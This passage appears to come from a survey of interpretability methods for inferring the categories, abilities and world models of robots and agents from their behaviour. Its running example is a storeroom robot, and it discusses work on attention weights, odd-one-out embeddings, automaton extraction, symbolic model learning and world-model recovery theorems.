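To estimate how attention is divided, the group uses Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model, which assumes that the animal compares each new item with remembered examples. The distance between item i and example a is

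d = Σ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xₐₘ|

where xᵢₘ is the value of item i on feature m, and wₘ is the weight, or attention, given to that feature. Similarity falls off with distance as e^(−cd), where c measures how sharply the animal tells items apart. If the animal has no general bias towards either answer, the probability that it answers "A" is the item's total similarity to the A examples, divided by its total similarity to all the examples. The researcher looks for the weights that best predict the animal's actual choices.

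The same calculation applies to the robot in the storeroom. Suppose it remembers leaving a crate that was red, heavy and warm, and moving one that had none of these properties. It now meets a crate that is only red. If c = 3 and the weights are 0.8 for colour and 0.1 each for heaviness and warmth, the new crate is at distance 0.2 from the crate it left and 0.8 from the crate it moved. The similarities are about 0.55 and 0.09, so the robot should leave the new crate about 86% of the time. If all three weights are equal, the probability drops to about 27%. The manager could therefore estimate how much each property counts by running repeated trials with a few such crates, which would teach him more than asking which single property the robot uses.

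The measured weight of each cue depends on how strong the experimenter makes the cues. A bright red crate that is barely warm is a poor test of colour against warmth. The experimenter would need to vary both and find out how much warmth outweighs a given amount of red.

### Which of three is the odd one out?

Cue-conflict tests require the experimenter to have two particular features in mind, whereas odd-one-out judgements require less of a theory beforehand. The experimenter presents three items, A, B and C, and asks which one belongs least with the others. If the agent picks C, it judges A and B to be more similar to each other than either is to C.

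An experimenter might ask someone which of three crates is the odd one out. Crate A is red and heavy, B is red and light, and C is grey and heavy. Someone who picks C is probably grouping by colour, and someone who picks B is probably grouping by weight, even though the experimenter didn't ask about either property. Choices across many different sets of three can show how much each property matters.

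To turn the choices into a map, a computer gives each item a list of numbers, one for each dimension. It calculates the similarity s of two items by multiplying their numbers on each dimension and adding up the results. The probability that C is the odd one out is then

e^s(A,B) / (e^s(A,B) + e^s(A,C) + e^s(B,C))

Suppose the first dimension is redness and the second is heaviness, and that A is (2, 1), B is (2, 0) and C is (0, 1). The similarity is 4 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and 0 for B and C. The model predicts that C will be the odd one out about 94% of the time. In practice, the computer starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The experimenter can check the result against choices the computer did not use.

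A hundred crates make 161,700 sets of three. Experimenters don't have to test them all, because a five-dimensional map of the crates has only 500 numbers to estimate, five for each crate.

Rotating the whole map leaves every similarity unchanged, so the choices alone do not determine which directions count as the dimensions. A common solution is to forbid negative numbers and prefer maps in which most numbers are zero, which tends to give dimensions that people can interpret. The experimenter then looks at the items that score highest on a dimension and names it, for example "heavy". This name is an interpretation, and someone else might look at the same items and call the dimension "large".

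Hebart and colleagues (2020) used odd-one-out judgements to study people, and Du and colleagues (2025) used them to study multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text. These models can answer in words, as people can, but a robot without language needs another way to answer.

### What counts as a robot's choice

Pigeons in these experiments respond by pecking. A robot's response could be almost anything it does differently with different items, such as moving a crate or leaving it, taking one route or another, or gripping more or less tightly. Graded measures are often better than yes-or-no ones. Herrnstein and colleagues recorded how fast their pigeons pecked, which let them rank all 80 pictures in a session instead of dividing them into two groups.

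An experimenter could also train a robot to sort items into two bins, or to remove one item from a set of three, but the training might create the category the experimenter hoped to find. Herrnstein and Loveland concluded that an animal forms a concept when the situation requires one, as their training did. Such training can show what an animal is able to learn. The storeroom manager wants to know which categories his robot already has, so he would do better to stop it learning during the tests, or to use behaviour that nobody trained.

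Animal researchers have ways of finding out which categories an animal responds to. Male pigeons court silent videos of female pigeons, but Shimizu found that their displays were much shorter or absent when the video showed another species or an empty chamber. Ryan and Lea found that only one of six pigeons could learn to tell photographs of two other pigeons apart. Yet when they let pigeons get used to certain live birds and then introduced a new one, the pigeons readily noticed it. This last method would work on any robot that inspects unfamiliar things more closely than familiar ones. The experimenter would show it red crates until it stopped inspecting them, and then see whether a heavier red crate made it start again.

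A similar test could replace the odd-one-out question. Suppose the robot keeps learning at work, and it drops crate A because the surface is slippery. The manager can then measure how much more tightly it grips B and C. If it grips B much more tightly but C about the same as before, it has in effect grouped A with B for gripping. It might group the crates differently when planning a route.

Where the robot points its camera may be a clue to what it responds to, but it could point the camera at the label on a crate while deciding by weight. Castro and colleagues review experiments in which pigeons pecked more and more at the relevant part of a picture as they learned. Those experiments suggested that the birds' attention was narrowly focused, while the group's model of the birds' choices suggested that it was spread out. The stimuli were different, which may explain the disagreement.

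### What people see in a learning robot

A much easier method is to watch the robot and describe what it seems to notice. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied how people do this. They interviewed nine people who had watched an agent learn to cross a grid, then showed 34 others videos of two simulated robots. One robot had to clean a room without breaking furniture, and the other had to push a box of medication across a table. The researchers sorted 1,105 statements from 816 written responses into four themes: the robot's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. Each theme had four subdivisions.

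The observers' estimates of how much each robot had learned tracked its actual progress, including the point where one robot overtook the other. The observers were less reliable about what a robot was trying to do. In the interviews, one inferred that the robot wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although safety was not part of its reward.

Observers also credited the robots with categories. One wrote that the cleaning robot "has learned what furniture is", and another that it had divided the room into four quadrants. But the robot used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each state. Such a robot can learn to avoid every vase in the room without having a category that covers vases. A transfer test that put a vase in a new place would have revealed this, because the robot would not have learned to avoid it there.

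The questions probably encouraged these descriptions. The interviewers asked what was going on in the agent's brain, and the later questionnaire asked directly about goals and knowledge. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge that the interview wording may have contributed. They wanted to know how human teachers understand robots, though, so mistaken descriptions were as useful to them as correct ones.

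*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a more systematic way to describe behaviour, a taxonomy called Act-ONOMY. It is for software agents that use language models to carry out long tasks, such as repairing code, and that record their reasoning and actions in writing. It has 10 types of action, such as planning, evaluating and reflecting, divided into 46 subtypes and 120 finer categories. The team built it from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers, starting from an existing theoretical framework. An automated tool applies the labels to an agent's records.

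The labels can reveal patterns that a success rate would hide. In one failed attempt to repair software, the agent noted that it ought to test its change, recognised that it couldn't, and submitted the work anyway. Gao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 32 other attempts and found it in four of the 16 failures and one of the 16 successes. These numbers are too small to show much, but they suggest the pattern is worth investigating.

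However, these categories are the researchers' own. Two members of the team labelled 20 new sentences independently, and their agreement on the main types was 0.87, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. People can therefore use the labels consistently, but this does not show that an agent itself distinguishes planning from reasoning. The team kept "reflecting" and "learning" apart on theoretical grounds, although the papers they drew on often used the two words interchangeably. Gao and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for signs of these categories inside the models.

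### The experimenter's choice of items

The main objection to psychological experiments on robots is that they have a milder form of the same problem. Although the agent makes the choices, the experimenter selects the items and so limits which dimensions can appear in the results.

Weisman and Spetch describe a mistake of this kind made by biologists. Based on differences that people can see, biologists had classified males and females as looking alike in 69% of the more than 5,000 species of perching birds, and had developed a theory to explain why there were so many such species. But birds can also see ultraviolet light. When Eaton used a model of bird vision to examine 139 of these species, he found that the sexes looked different in over 90% of them.

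An odd-one-out experiment can fail in the same way. If every crate has the same value v on some dimension, that dimension adds v² to the similarity of every pair. This multiplies all three terms in the formula by the same factor, which cancels out, so the choices are the same as if the dimension did not exist. A robot might be very sensitive to how crates reflect infrared light, but an experiment whose crates all reflect it equally would never show this.

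One reply is to use a large and varied collection of items instead of a few designed ones. Herrnstein and colleagues photographed trees in all four seasons, near and far, and often off-centre or partly hidden. Such a collection will also vary in properties that nobody thought about. But these properties may vary together, as red, heavy and warm do in the storeroom, so the manager would still need conflict tests to separate them.

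It also helps to use real objects, or recordings from the robot's own sensors, instead of photographs made for people. Weisman and Spetch recommend checking whether what an animal learns from pictures transfers to the objects themselves, and the other way round. A robot's designers usually know what its sensors can detect, so they can at least list the signals that might matter, even if they can't list the categories the robot has built from them.

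Experimenters can also look for regular behaviour that the known properties don't explain. Herrnstein and colleagues tested whether pigeons could pick out pictures of water, and also whether the birds agreed about which pictures without water looked most like it. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, three birds pecking at random would average about 0.33, but the actual scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. The pigeons therefore seemed to share distinctions that the experimenters' classification did not include. Some of the agreement may have arisen because all the birds saw the pictures in the same order and tended to peck less as a session went on.

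The storeroom manager can avoid that problem by presenting the same crates on several days, in a different order each time. If the robot consistently treats two crates differently even though they match on every property he has recorded, his list is incomplete. He can then compare the two crates more closely, perhaps notice that one is glossy, and paint a new pair to test whether gloss makes the difference.

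## Can a robot be questioned to obtain a symbolic model of its abilities?

So far the storeroom manager has designed every test himself. A program can design the tests for him if he accepts a description in a fixed form, which lists the robot's actions, what each one requires and what it changes. Researchers in automated planning have long written such descriptions for machines. They call an action's requirements its preconditions and its changes its effects, and both consist of predicates. For lifting a crate, the preconditions might be that the gripper is empty and the crate is on the floor. The effects might be that the gripper holds the crate and the crate is no longer on the floor.

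### Giving the robot plans to try

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents a program that works out a symbolic model of an agent whose software nobody can inspect. The program needs the names of the agent's actions, a simulator in which the agent can act, and a vocabulary of predicates from the user. Each predicate comes with a rule for telling whether it is true in a given simulator state.

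A query consists of a starting state and a plan. The agent attempts the plan in the simulator, and its answer is the number of steps it completed and the state it ended up in. A robot can therefore answer without a language or any record of its own preconditions.

The program can't try every possible description because there are too many. A predicate can appear as true, as false or not at all in an action's preconditions, and likewise in its effects, which makes nine combinations. Two of these are redundant, because an action doesn't need to give a predicate a value that its preconditions already require. That leaves seven combinations for each action and predicate, so two actions and five predicates allow 7¹⁰ descriptions, or about 282 million.

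The program instead works on one predicate in one place at a time. Suppose it is working out how "heavy" figures in the preconditions of lifting. There are three candidates: the crate must be heavy, it must not be heavy, or its weight doesn't matter. The program picks two of them and searches for a query for which they predict different results. "Must be heavy" and "doesn't matter" differ on light crates, so the query consists of a light crate on the floor and a plan to lift it. The robot lifts the crate, which rules out "must be heavy".

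The remaining candidate models differ on whether the robot can lift heavy crates. The robot fails to lift one, but this doesn't show which models are right, because the crate may have been out of reach or the gripper full. The program therefore looks for a state in which the robot can lift a crate, then changes one predicate at a time to see which affect the result. If the robot can lift a crate when it is light, but not when the same crate in the same place is heavy, then lifting requires that the crate not be heavy.

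Queries with longer plans can also test effects. If the plan is to lift the same crate twice, the robot completes only one step. Suppose a candidate description requires the crate to be on the floor but leaves out that lifting removes it from there. That candidate is wrong, because it predicts two completed steps.

When the program rules out "must be heavy", it also rules out every complete description that includes this precondition. The number of queries therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of predicates times the number of actions. Verma and colleagues tried the program on ten standard planning problems. The smallest had 5 predicates and 3 actions and took 17 queries. The largest, based on the card game FreeCell, had 100 predicates and 10 actions and took 535. In two further tests, the agents reported states as pictures, and the researchers wrote an image classifier for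 each predicate. The program again found the correct description, after an average of 201 and 252 queries respectively.

They also compared it with FAMA, a program that learns from records of behaviour and does not choose its own tests. FAMA sometimes got close to the correct description sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as it received more records. When the records did not cover everything the actions could do, it added predicates that did not belong. The storeroom manager would make the same mistake if he concluded from his record that the robot can move only cold crates.

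These are good results, but every test problem had a hidden description of exactly the kind the program searched for. A robot that learned its skills from camera images might not have such a description.

The program's findings also differ from what the manager wants to know. In these tests, the robot carries out plans that somebody else has chosen, so it may lift red crates in every query but leave them alone when it chooses for itself. A robot may also fail to lift heavy crates only because its motor is weak. "Not heavy" would then be a correct precondition for lifting, even if nothing in the robot distinguishes heavy crates from light ones.

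### Abilities without names

A list of actions is not much use if the actions are very small. An agent that plays a video game may have only keystrokes as actions, and we learn little about its abilities from knowing that it can press E. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) therefore extends the method to find larger units of behaviour, called capabilities.

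One example is a game in which the hero has to defeat a monster, pick up a key and leave through a door. The program gives the agent random tasks and records every state it passes through. It then translates each state into the user's vocabulary. Successive states that look the same in that vocabulary count as one. Each change that remains, such as the monster's disappearance while the hero is next to it, is a candidate capability. To find out exactly when the agent has this capability, the program sets up one state, specifies another, and records whether the agent can get from the first to the second by its own methods.

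Verma and colleagues tested this on four simple games with two kinds of agent. Search agents looked for a route to whatever state the program specified, while policy agents followed hand-written rules. The policy agents usually needed more queries, because many queries specified a sequence of states that didn't fit the agent's policy. A failure therefore sometimes meant only that the agent would never take that route, even though the game allowed it. This makes the method more useful than the first for learning about a robot's habits, but the resulting description doesn't separate what the robot can't do from what it doesn't do.

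The descriptions do help people. In an online study, 41 participants read descriptions of the keystrokes and 43 read descriptions of six capabilities that the program had found. All then answered five questions about how the agent could get from one pictured state of the game to another. Those who had read about capabilities were faster on every question and gave more correct answers overall. This shows that the descriptions are convenient for people, but they might be so even if the agent's own workings had nothing in common with them.

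Because real robots sometimes drop things, *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) allows an action to have several possible outcomes. In its main example, a café robot that tries to pick up an item under the right conditions succeeds with probability 0.7, loses its charge with probability 0.2, and otherwise changes nothing. A query now contains a set of instructions that depend on the situation, such as "if the arm is empty and there is something on the table, pick it up". The simulated robot follows these instructions several times (five in the experiments). The program first works out which outcomes are possible, then estimates their probabilities from how often they occurred.

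The researchers tested this program on five simulated systems and compared it with an earlier program, GLIB, on four of them. The new program reached the accuracy at which one version of GLIB stopped improving, using at most 4% as many samples. GLIB was slightly faster in one case, a warehouse robot with two capabilities, one of which always had the same outcome.

### When a word is missing

The manager's vocabulary might lack a predicate that the robot's behaviour depends on, but this is sometimes harmless. In the game with the monster, the hero has to face the monster to defeat it, and the vocabulary has no predicate for the direction he is facing. The program can still correctly report that the agent can defeat the monster when the hero is next to it, because the hero can always turn round.

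Verma and colleagues generalise this into a condition they call local connectivity. If two states look the same in the user's vocabulary, the agent must be able to get from either to the other. Their proofs that the program's descriptions are correct depend on this condition.

Gloss would violate it if the robot's gripper slipped on glossy crates and the vocabulary had no word for "glossy". The program would describe a glossy red crate and a matt red crate identically, but the robot can't turn one into the other. The same query would then succeed with the matt crate and fail with the glossy one. A program that allows for chance might model lifting red crates as random, although the robot is consistent. The manager could take unexplained randomness as a sign that a word is missing, and look for it.

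Verma and colleagues prove that what the program learns is sound even if the vocabulary contains only some of the predicates in the true description, meaning that every precondition and effect it lists is real. But the list is only certain to be complete if the user has supplied all the predicates. The manager might therefore learn, correctly, that the gripper must be empty before the robot can lift a crate, without learning that the crate must be matt. He can safely read the list as the least the robot needs, but it may need more.

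A simulator can make things worse by completely hiding the fact that a predicate is missing. If its designers made every red crate glossy and every other crate matt, the program will list "not red" as a precondition of lifting. This description will be correct for every crate in the simulator but wrong for any matt red crate in the storeroom.

### Building a machine that behaves the same way

Another approach is to describe a robot as a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states in which each input leads from the current state to the next. An algorithm can find the states, so the user doesn't need to suggest them.

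In 1987 Dana Angluin published such an algorithm, L*, which uses two kinds of query. With a membership query, it asks how the system responds to a given sequence of inputs. With an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the answer includes a sequence on which it fails.

Suppose crates pass the robot on a belt, and the robot switches on a warning light whenever the last two crates were both warm. L* starts by checking the light before any crate has passed, after one warm crate and after one cold crate. The light is off each time, so L* proposes an automaton with one state, in which the light never comes on. The manager replies that the light comes on after two warm crates. L* therefore starts checking both whether the light is on and whether one more warm crate would turn it on.

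| Crates so far | Light now | Light after one more warm crate |
|---|---|---|
| None | off | off |
| Cold | off | off |
| Warm | off | on |
| Warm, cold | off | off |
| Warm, warm | on | on |
| Warm, warm, cold | off | off |
| Warm, warm, warm | on | on |

The results form only three different patterns, "off, off", "off, on" and "on, on", and L* makes each of them a state. The automaton it now proposes is correct. Each state is a group of behaviourally equivalent histories, so L* is a practical way of finding such groups. However, L* doesn't name the states. The manager could call the second one "a warm crate has just passed" or "one more warm crate will turn on the light", and nothing in the table is a reason to prefer either name.

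L* has the vocabulary problem too, because it needs a list of possible inputs, and here the manager chose "warm" and "cold". If every warm crate on the belt is also red, a robot that responds to colour will give him the same automaton as one that responds to temperature.

Equivalence queries are another difficulty, because a robot cannot judge whether an automaton describes it correctly. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) gives a partial solution for recurrent networks, which are neural networks that carry a memory from each input to the next. The networks in the paper read a string of characters and either accept or reject it. The researchers divide a network's possible internal states into a few regions and treat each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. They then compare this automaton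 with the one L* proposed. If the two disagree about a string, the researchers run the network on it to find out which is wrong. L* receives the string as a counterexample if its automaton is wrong; otherwise, the researchers divide one of the regions further.

Every state in the final automaton must be justified by some input on which the network behaved differently. But even if the two automata match, both may describe the network incorrectly.

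For each of seven simple, standard test languages, the method extracted the correct automaton in under two seconds. Another network learned to recognise strings with balanced brackets. No finite automaton can do this for every nesting depth, but the automata that L* proposed handled increasing depths as it received counterexamples. The researchers also found a string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on about 44,000 training strings.

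Extraction failed for a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network had a perfect score on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet the method soon found that it accepted several strings with no @ sign. After about three minutes, L* produced an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings, and it had produced no better one by the time limit of 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. The failure is still informative, because a simple automaton could have represented a network that had learned the intended rule.

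### What a state stands for

A robot with a camera has no alphabet of inputs, because it may never receive exactly the same image twice. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) obtain one from the neural network itself. They use recurrent networks that play Atari games and whose memory is a long list of continuous numbers. They train a small additional network to compress this list into a few units and then reconstruct it. Each unit can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the number of possible memories is finite. A second small network does the same for the features that the game-playing network extracts from each image.

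Koul and colleagues insert both small networks into the player, let it play, and record which memory state follows which. The result is a Moore machine, an automaton in which every state has an action attached. A standard procedure then merges states wherever this doesn't change the behaviour. One perfect player of the tennis-like game Pong needed only three memory states and ten kinds of observation.

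Treating those three states as the player's three concepts doesn't work, as Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. Images that look quite different to people, and seem to show different situations in the game, often belonged to the same state. The merging procedure preserves only behaviour. The number of states also depended on the size of the small networks. For Space Invaders, one size led to a merged machine with 30 states and a larger size to one with 11, although both machines scored 1,820.

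Danesh and colleagues therefore went back to the machines as they were before merging, which had hundreds or thousands of states, and looked for decision points, where the next state depends on what the player observes. They removed all but one branch at each decision point. In all seven Atari games they studied, the resulting machine played a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what was on the screen, and scored as well as before. One of the Space Invaders machines had 102 decision points before the branches were removed.

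This was possible because these versions of the games were deterministic, so the same moves always had the same results. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, two decision points remained, and Danesh and colleagues could interpret what the machine did at them. But the Atari results are easy to misinterpret. The machine responded to differences in the image, but its score did not depend on those responses. Someone who saw it act differently depending on where an alien was might still reasonably say that it kept track of aliens in order to avoid them.

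### Symbols from a robot's skills

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) starts with an agent that already has a set of skills, such as pushing and lifting, and constructs the symbols it would need in order to plan with them. Each symbol stands for a set of states. For each skill, the important sets are the states in which it can start and the states in which it can end.

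Suppose that the storeroom robot can lift a crate that is between 20 and 60 centimetres away, and that pushing a crate always leaves it between 30 and 50 centimetres away. Every state in which a push can end is one in which a lift can start, so the robot can rely on the plan "push, then lift". In symbols, the plan will work if

E(push) ⊆ S(lift)

where E(push) is the set of states in which a push can end and S(lift) is the set in which a lift can start. To plan, the robot needs to know whether a crate belongs to S(lift), but not its exact distance. In an earlier paper, *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez showed that symbols for the preconditions and effects of an agent's actions are both necessary and sufficient for this kind of planning.

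If a push leaves the crate anywhere between 50 and 70 centimetres away, the plan will work only some of the time. In *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez handle such cases by having a symbol represent a probability distribution over states instead of a set of states. If every distance in that range is equally likely, the lift will be possible half the time.

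These symbols are closer to Borgo's idea of a robot's ontology than any list the manager could write, because they depend on the robot's body and abilities. A robot with a longer arm would have a different S(lift), and a robot that can't lift anything wouldn't need the symbol. The method could also produce symbols that nobody would have thought of.

But the procedure finds the distinctions a robot needs for planning, which aren't necessarily the ones it makes. A robot that has learned to push and lift by reflex may never plan, and the procedure would still give it the same symbols. The procedure also has to learn from examples which states belong to each set. If all the crates the robot has failed to lift were red, heavy and warm, S(lift) could exclude red crates, heavy crates or warm crates and fit the examples equally well.

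The symbols also come without names or explanations. Verma and colleagues object that people can't interpret them, although someone could look at example states from a set and try to describe what they have in common. *Learning Portable Representations* also points out that the symbols are specific to the task in which the agent learned them. If the manager worked out what 50 of them meant in one storeroom, he might have to start again in the next.

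### Predicates from a language model

The manager's own words are easy to understand but may leave out something important. Symbols from the robot's skills tend to leave out less that is important, but are harder to understand. A vision-language model, which handles pictures as well as text, might combine the two. Pomarlan and colleagues noted that robots with foundation models already learn some predicates that their designers didn't provide.

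In the storeroom, the manager could give the model photographs of crates that the robot lifted and crates that it dropped, and ask how they differ. The model might return the predicates "glossy", "wet" and "has a handle". A program would then use the model to label every crate with these predicates, and keep only the predicates that help predict whether the robot will drop a crate.

The predicates use words the model learned from human writing, and the robot's successes and failures determine which predicates remain. A missing word would be less likely, because the model can suggest far more properties than the manager would think of. He would also understand the suggestions, which he might not if they were symbols derived from the robot's skills.

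However, the model's suggestions will tend to be things that people have words for and that show up in photographs. They are unlikely to include the way crates reflect infrared light or a slight vibration in the robot's arm, even if the robot responds to one of these. They may instead include something visible that usually occurs with the real cause, and the program will keep that predicate because it predicts well. The manager should therefore test a suggested predicate by intervention before relying on it, as he would test one of his own.

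A familiar word can also mislead. In this procedure, "wet" applies to any crate the model labels wet, which may include dry crates with a shiny plastic cover. The manager will take the word in its ordinary sense. He can check whether the two uses match by comparing the model's labels with his own, especially for crates that the robot treats unexpectedly.

Whether an invented predicate belongs to the robot depends on what the robot does with it. If the manager uses "wet" only to describe a finished robot, the predicate is part of his description and may correspond to nothing inside the robot. But if the robot's planning software uses the label, and sends the robot to fetch a cloth whenever a crate is labelled wet, then changing the label would change the plan even if the crate stayed the same. The robot would then have the predicate in a much stronger sense, at least for planning, though the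 network that controls its grip might still rely on something else.

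## Can the robot's model of the world be recovered from its choices?

A list of a robot's abilities leaves out how likely the robot thinks each action is to work. A storeroom manager who sees a robot pull a crate off a shelf can't tell from that whether it expected to succeed nine times in ten or only half the time. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned roughly what its actions lead to, and that an observer can work out from the agent's choices alone what it has learned.

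According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), the term "world model" is still loosely defined, and people use it for anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, to mean a set of estimated probabilities, one for each combination of a state s, an action a and a next state s′. Each estimate must be within a known distance of the true probability p that taking action a in state s leads to s′.

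### What the theorem assumes

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. The next state can depend only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so a storeroom where crates can break permanently does not strictly qualify. The agent must also always be able to see which state it is in.

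The agent must accept goals. The simplest goal is to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. They can also be alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so the cleaning goal has depth 3.

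The last assumption concerns competence. For every goal up to some maximum depth N,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. It must also be deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same choice when it has the same goal and the same history.

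Richens and colleagues assume that somebody can give the agent goals, but not that it plans or has consistent preferences. Their method therefore doesn't apply to the storeroom robot described so far, which moves some crates and leaves others but can't take instructions.

### A bet on ten attempts

Suppose that the manager's robot does take instructions, and when it pulls a crate from a shelf, the crate lands on the trolley with probability 0.7. The manager tells it to pull ten times, going back to a loaded shelf after each attempt, and it can achieve its goal by succeeding either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must commit to one of these with its first action. Pulling commits it to "at most r", and turning round commits it to "more than r".

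The number of successes follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of exactly r successes is the number of ways to choose r of the ten attempts, times 0.7^r × 0.3^(10−r). Adding these probabilities gives the robot's chances.

| r | At most r successes | More than r successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
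| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

The algorithm raises r one step at a time until the robot first chooses "at most r". The best possible robot switches at r = 7. The algorithm's estimate is (k − ½)/n, where k is the value of r at which the robot switches and n is the number of attempts, which gives 0.65 here. (To prove their general error bound, Richens and colleagues use k/n instead, which gives 0.7.) The best possible robot would switch at 7 for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, so ten attempts can't give a very precise estimate.

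The manager only needs to see the robot's first action each time, so he can stop it before it pulls ten crates. He can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state to get the complete model.

The manager's estimate is less reliable if the robot is less competent. If δ is 0.5, the robot may switch at 6, 7 or 8, because each gives it at least half the best available chance. The manager's estimate would then be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

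### How accurate the estimates are

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ always satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where p is the true probability, N is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent and δ is its failure rate. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the shelf and pulling, and one for the result. The opening action adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For the best possible robot, the bound is then about 0.145. With 100 attempts, which make a depth of 201, it drops to about 0.046.

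Depth can make up for a high failure rate. A robot with a failure rate δ of 0.9 at depth 201 has the same bound as a perfect robot at depth 21. Any agent with a failure rate below 1 must contain an arbitrarily accurate model if it keeps to that rate for deep enough goals. When δ is small and N is large, the error shrinks faster than the formula implies, roughly as δ/√N + 1/N.

The bound is less useful for rare events. If one pull in a hundred brings down the shelf, the bound at depth 201 is also about one in a hundred, so the estimate could be zero. A robot can therefore be competent at all these goals without having learned that the shelf sometimes falls, and whether it has learned this may be what the manager most wants to know.

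The proof uses only a small set of bets like the one above, not every goal up to depth N. Richens and colleagues also say that it shows only that the robot's policy encodes a model, not whether the robot uses one to plan. A robot with a stored answer to every possible bet would satisfy the theorem even if it never predicted anything.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at goals it has to achieve with its next action but hopeless at longer ones, nobody can work out anything about the probabilities from its choices.

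The robot only has to know which action is most likely to work. If pulling is more likely than pushing to free a crate, it will pull, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. For the proof, Richens and colleagues consider an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are. The algorithm's bets avoid this problem by making the agent compare different numbers of successes of one action instead of different actions.

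### Testing the algorithm

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent wandered at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, built a model from what happened, and used the model to plan. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience. The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices.

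In the simpler version, a robot chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a pull succeeds with probability 0.7, the probability of ten successes in a row is about 0.028, compared with 0.09 for two failures in a row and 0.027 for three. A competent robot therefore prefers ten successes to three failures, but not to two. To estimate the success probability p from these choices, the algorithm takes the midpoint of two and three and solves p¹⁰ = (1 − p)^2.5, which gives about 0.72.

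For agents with 500 steps of experience, the average error was 0.171 at a goal depth of 10. For agents with 10,000 steps, it was 0.066 at the same depth and 0.031 at a depth of 200. Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption about competence. The algorithm still worked well, which suggests that good average performance can be enough.

Deeper goals barely helped with the least experienced agents, whose average error was still 0.155 at a depth of 600. Most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own models, which they had built from very little data.

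All of these agents had an explicit model and planned with it, which made them an easy case. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model from such agents. It does not test the theorem's more surprising implication, that a competent enough agent must contain a model even if it learned only by trial and error, without an explicit one.

### Agents that choose at random or cannot see where they are

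*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, and it may not be able to tell which state it is in.

An agent that chooses at random can hide some of what it knows. If δ is 0.5, it can toss a coin before every bet and still have at least half the best available chance, so its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be less than 0.5, and looks for the point at which the agent becomes more likely to choose "at most r" than "more than r". In practice, the manager would have to offer each bet many times to find out which choice was more common. For n attempts, Cifuentes proves that

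|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). For the crate-pulling robot with ten attempts and a δ of 0.2, this comes to about 0.37, compared with 0.16 for a deterministic robot. With a thousand attempts, the two bounds are about 0.022 and 0.016.

Cifuentes also shows that the bets can be much simpler. Ten attempts can turn out in 1,024 orders of success and failure, and the original bet divides them all between its two alternatives. A bet with just two sequences, a run of successes or a run of failures, is enough to recover the probabilities from a deterministic agent. Its error also shrinks faster than the original bet's as the length n grows, in proportion to (log n)/n.

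The result about agents that can't see which state they are in is harder to believe. It holds even if the agent's sensors give the same reading everywhere, so it never finds out whether it has achieved anything. The result holds because these goals have no time limit. After its first action, the agent can move at random until it happens to have pulled ten crates, and no other strategy would give it a better chance. Its only decision is which bet to take, and for that it needs to know how often pulling works. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

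### Whose categories does the method recover?

In all these results, the manager chooses the states, such as "crate on the shelf" and "crate on the trolley", and the algorithm finds the probability of getting from one to the other. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They aimed to show that the agent has learned how its environment works, and did not try to recover how the agent itself represents that environment.

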